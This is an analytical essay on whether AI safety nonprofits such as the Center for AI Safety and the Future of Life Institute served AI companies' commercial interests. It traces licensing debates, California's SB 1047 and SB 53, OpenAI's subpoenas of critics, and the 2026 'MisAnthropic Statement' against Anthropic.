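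None of these ties involves an AI company paying for either statement. Elon Musk comes closest to fitting the critics' description. He had been a major donor to the institute, and he signed the pause letter in the same month that he incorporated xAI, a competitor to OpenAI. He stood to gain from a pause that held back OpenAI, but the institute also asked for things that would have hurt xAI, and Altman, whose company led the field, did not sign the letter. Kayser-Bril points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium observed one. Dan Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI in the summer of 2023, for a salary of one dollar.

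### Who would gain from licenses

The most specific accusation that the organizations served the AI companies' commercial interests concerned licensing, which would require a company to get the government's permission to build the most advanced models. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with such a system, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". OpenAI and Anthropic would be among those companies.

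Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that the opposite was true. He said rules for frontier models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", while start-ups and independent researchers would be exempt because they build less dangerous systems.

Levine and Raji can both be right, about different companies. Suppose a license costs $10 million a year and applies only to companies that train models above a certain size. A company that spends $1 billion a year on training pays 1 percent more. A start-up that builds a scheduling app on a small model pays nothing, as Levine said. But a challenger with $100 million, trying to train its first large model, pays 10 percent more and may also wait months for approval. Raji's argument applies to this challenger, the kind of company most likely to threaten OpenAI, so it is the better argument about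 competition at the frontier. Levine's is better about the rest of the industry. If lawmakers set the threshold as a fixed amount of computing power, though, more small companies will cross it every year as computing gets cheaper.

Several people in Open Philanthropy's network wanted AI licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee, and so did Paul Scharre, a defense analyst whose research the foundation had funded. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. The critics were therefore right that the advocates wanted licensing, but less right that it was meant to serve the AI companies. Altman supported licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was one of the two companies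 that Open Philanthropy was supposedly helping, and the one in which its main donor held shares.

Raji's objection does not depend on anyone's motives. A licensing law could protect large companies even if everyone who campaigned for it disliked them.

### California's SB 1047

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, provided a better test than the licensing debate because companies had to take positions on specific legislation. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it that February. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who failed to comply.

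The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the center's lobbying arm, and Encode Justice were among the bill's sponsors, the term California uses for outside groups that put forward a bill and campaign for it. The Action Fund's sponsorship is hard to reconcile with the idea that the center was working for the leading laboratories. OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate such risks instead. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Andreessen's investment firm campaigned hard against it.

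Anthropic's position on the bill changed. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that the company "publicly opposed" it. That was true in July 2024, when Anthropic said it would support the bill only with substantial changes, including less power for the state to act before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made some of those changes, and in August Dario Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits now probably outweighed the costs. Musk also supported the bill, so the companies were split. Anthropic's conduct fits the theory that a leading company accepts regulation once it has helped write it, while OpenAI's fits the more familiar pattern of resisting rules that would cost a company money.

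OpenAI may still have wanted regulatory capture when it opposed the bill, since it might have preferred a federal licensing system that was easier to influence. But the critics predicted that the biggest companies would welcome expensive safety rules, and three of the biggest fought the bill, which exempted nearly all their smaller competitors.

Opponents of the bill accused Hendrycks himself of self-interest. He had helped found Gray Swan, a start-up that sold tools for testing the safety of AI systems. The company publicly announced its products in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. The website Pirate Wires argued that he stood to profit from the audits the bill required. Hendrycks denied that this was his motive, gave up his shares, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

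The complaint was fair, because a sponsor of a bill should not own part of a company that might sell the means of complying with it, and he gave up the shares only after others objected. But it differed from the accusation critics had made in 2023. The supposed bootlegger, in Yandle's terms, was now a small testing company whose likely customers were the laboratories that wanted the bill to fail.

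Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which he said might give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. A year earlier, Levine had defended the same limit as proof that frontier rules did not favor big companies.

### Subpoenas, super PACs and David Sacks

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Lansing calls it "far weaker" than its predecessor. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it in September.

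While the bill was pending, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized the company. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice), said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought one to his home. OpenAI wanted, among other things, his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. The Future of Life Institute and the Midas Project also received subpoenas. Musk was suing OpenAI over its conversion into a more conventional business, and OpenAI said it needed to know whether he was behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case but denied that he funded it. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

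Companies seldom subpoena groups that are secretly helping them, so the episode counts against the idea, raised by critics in 2023, that the organizations served OpenAI. Two years after that criticism, OpenAI suspected that its rival Musk was funding and orchestrating the groups. The suspicion had some basis in the institute's case, because Musk had paid for its first grants and signed its letter. The advocates' donors had enough ties across the industry to make either accusation sound plausible.

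On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the wave of state AI laws. He was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of what AI might become. Amodei answered that SB 53 placed its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and so spared the start-ups that Sacks said he was defending.

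The exemption weakens Sacks's case, since a law meant to crush small rivals would not usually exempt them. The law could still have favored Anthropic, which already published safety plans and could comply more cheaply than a large competitor that did not. But Sacks offered no evidence that the nonprofits had acted on Anthropic's behalf, and some of them had wanted a much stricter law than the one Anthropic endorsed.

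Eight days later the Future of Life Institute released its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Wozniak signed it. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who had all signed the center's one-sentence statement in 2023, did not. A ban would have forbidden what their companies were openly trying to build, so it is hard to see how the call served them.

Both sides were also spending on elections. Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had written a state AI safety bill. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*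 Public First Action backed candidates including Bores and Representative Valerie Foushee. Anthropic's employees had given another $401,250 to Bores, Foushee, Wiener and a Colorado legislator.

This spending makes it difficult to treat "the AI companies" as having one interest. It also gives critics their best evidence since 2023, because a leading AI company was now openly financing candidates who favored safety laws. Anthropic warned in the documents for its share sale that the rules it advocated could raise its costs and slow its growth. The warning is weak evidence of good faith, since companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, but a company boasting of a protected market would have written the opposite.

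### What the charge cost with officials

Anthropic took most of the political damage. Lansing recalls that Trump called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company". Officials still wanted to hear from the company because it was important, and Amodei attended Trump's meeting of AI executives in September 2026 after a private dinner with him.

Nonprofits have fewer resources to draw on. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said that after the subpoena his group struggled to find an insurer. In Congress, Ted Cruz had already described Open Philanthropy as an arm of the AI companies, and Sacks's accusation gave other Republicans a reason to treat any safety proposal as Anthropic's. But it is hard to identify a vote that the advocates lost for this reason. California passed SB 53 despite the subpoenas, and in 2026 the Center for AI Safety could still recruit a former acting secretary of commerce.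 The charge seems to have taken up the organizations' time, added to their legal fees and hurt their standing with people close to Sacks, but to have hurt them much less with lawmakers who already wanted regulation.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Relations between Anthropic and the advocates had been getting worse for months. In February 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, and dropped its commitments to pause on its own if it could not make the models safe. Transformer reports that Karnofsky led the revision. In October a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. Lansing says it would have let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

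Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that officials had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found this defense unsatisfactory. A week later, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) added that the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Critics of regulatory capture had predicted something close to this, with a company drafting a single federal law that would govern it and replace stricter state laws, but this time people who feared extinction were among those objecting.

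On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the center published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories wrote that Anthropic warned about AI that could improve itself beyond human control, "yet races to build it first". They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concluded that it was "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the center also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

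Hendrycks signed the statement, as did Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, David Krueger and Huw Price. Some fierce opponents of the movement also signed, including Émile Torres, who had argued that ideologues with billionaires' money manufactured the alarm, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The names displayed on the statement's page do not include Hinton, Bengio or Tallinn, who had led the early investment in the company.

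Torres could have signed without changing his mind about the advocates. Someone can think a movement is dangerous and still agree with its leaders that a particular company is dangerous. But the shared list of signatories makes it harder to argue that the movement and the companies are one coordinated bloc.

The Center for AI Safety was not fully clear about its own role. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the center had "joined a rare coalition" in signing the statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that the center had led the effort, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. Readers could have guessed this, since the contact addresses on the statement's page belonged to the center, and Constantin named it as the organizer the day after publication. The evasion was small, but the center had good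 reason to avoid it because critics accuse it of staging spontaneous agreement.

More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco on the day of the share sale, calling for a ban on AI that builds better AI. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to that vision.

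A determined critic could still find a commercial motive, because the signatories named only Anthropic and some of them run or helped found other AI companies. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI, which Hendrycks had advised. The signatories did acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals were in the same race. But nothing the center did could count as evidence against this interpretation, and the broader charge of capture has the same problem.

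### From conflict in 2026 back to intentions in 2023

The center could have been helping Anthropic in May 2023 even though it attacked the company in 2026, because allies can fall out. Moskovitz gave money to OpenAI and then broke with its leaders as it became more of a business. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan notes. Much of the anger in 2026 was about earlier promises that the company weakened that year, so it could not have existed in 2023.

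When the center published the extinction statement in 2023, its largest known current donor was Open Philanthropy, whose main benefactor owned part of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy made its exit grant that October. By 2026 the center had less to lose by attacking Anthropic, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence of how freely it could have acted earlier.

The later fights rule out a lasting arrangement in which the organizations did the companies' bidding. They leave open the possibility of a more limited exchange in May 2023, in which the center got the famous signatures it wanted and the executives got to look responsible. That exchange would have required no payment or plan, and the executives would have benefited even if Hendrycks had never thought about it. Evidence from 2023 is more useful for judging intent. The institute asked the leading companies to halt, Clark rejected licensing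 while the advocates supported it, and no known document shows a company asking for either statement.

Future donations may test the organizations' independence more than anything in 2023 did. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company's market value had fallen by about a third by 28 November, which would reduce the pledge to about $75 billion, still nearly twenty times what Coefficient Giving had given away in total by March. Many employees will also be able to sell or donate most of their shares from next spring.

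Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on gifts from employees of the leading laboratories. If the center accepted such gifts, a future statement in Anthropic's favor would be much harder to defend than the 2023 statement that Anthropic's chief executive signed.
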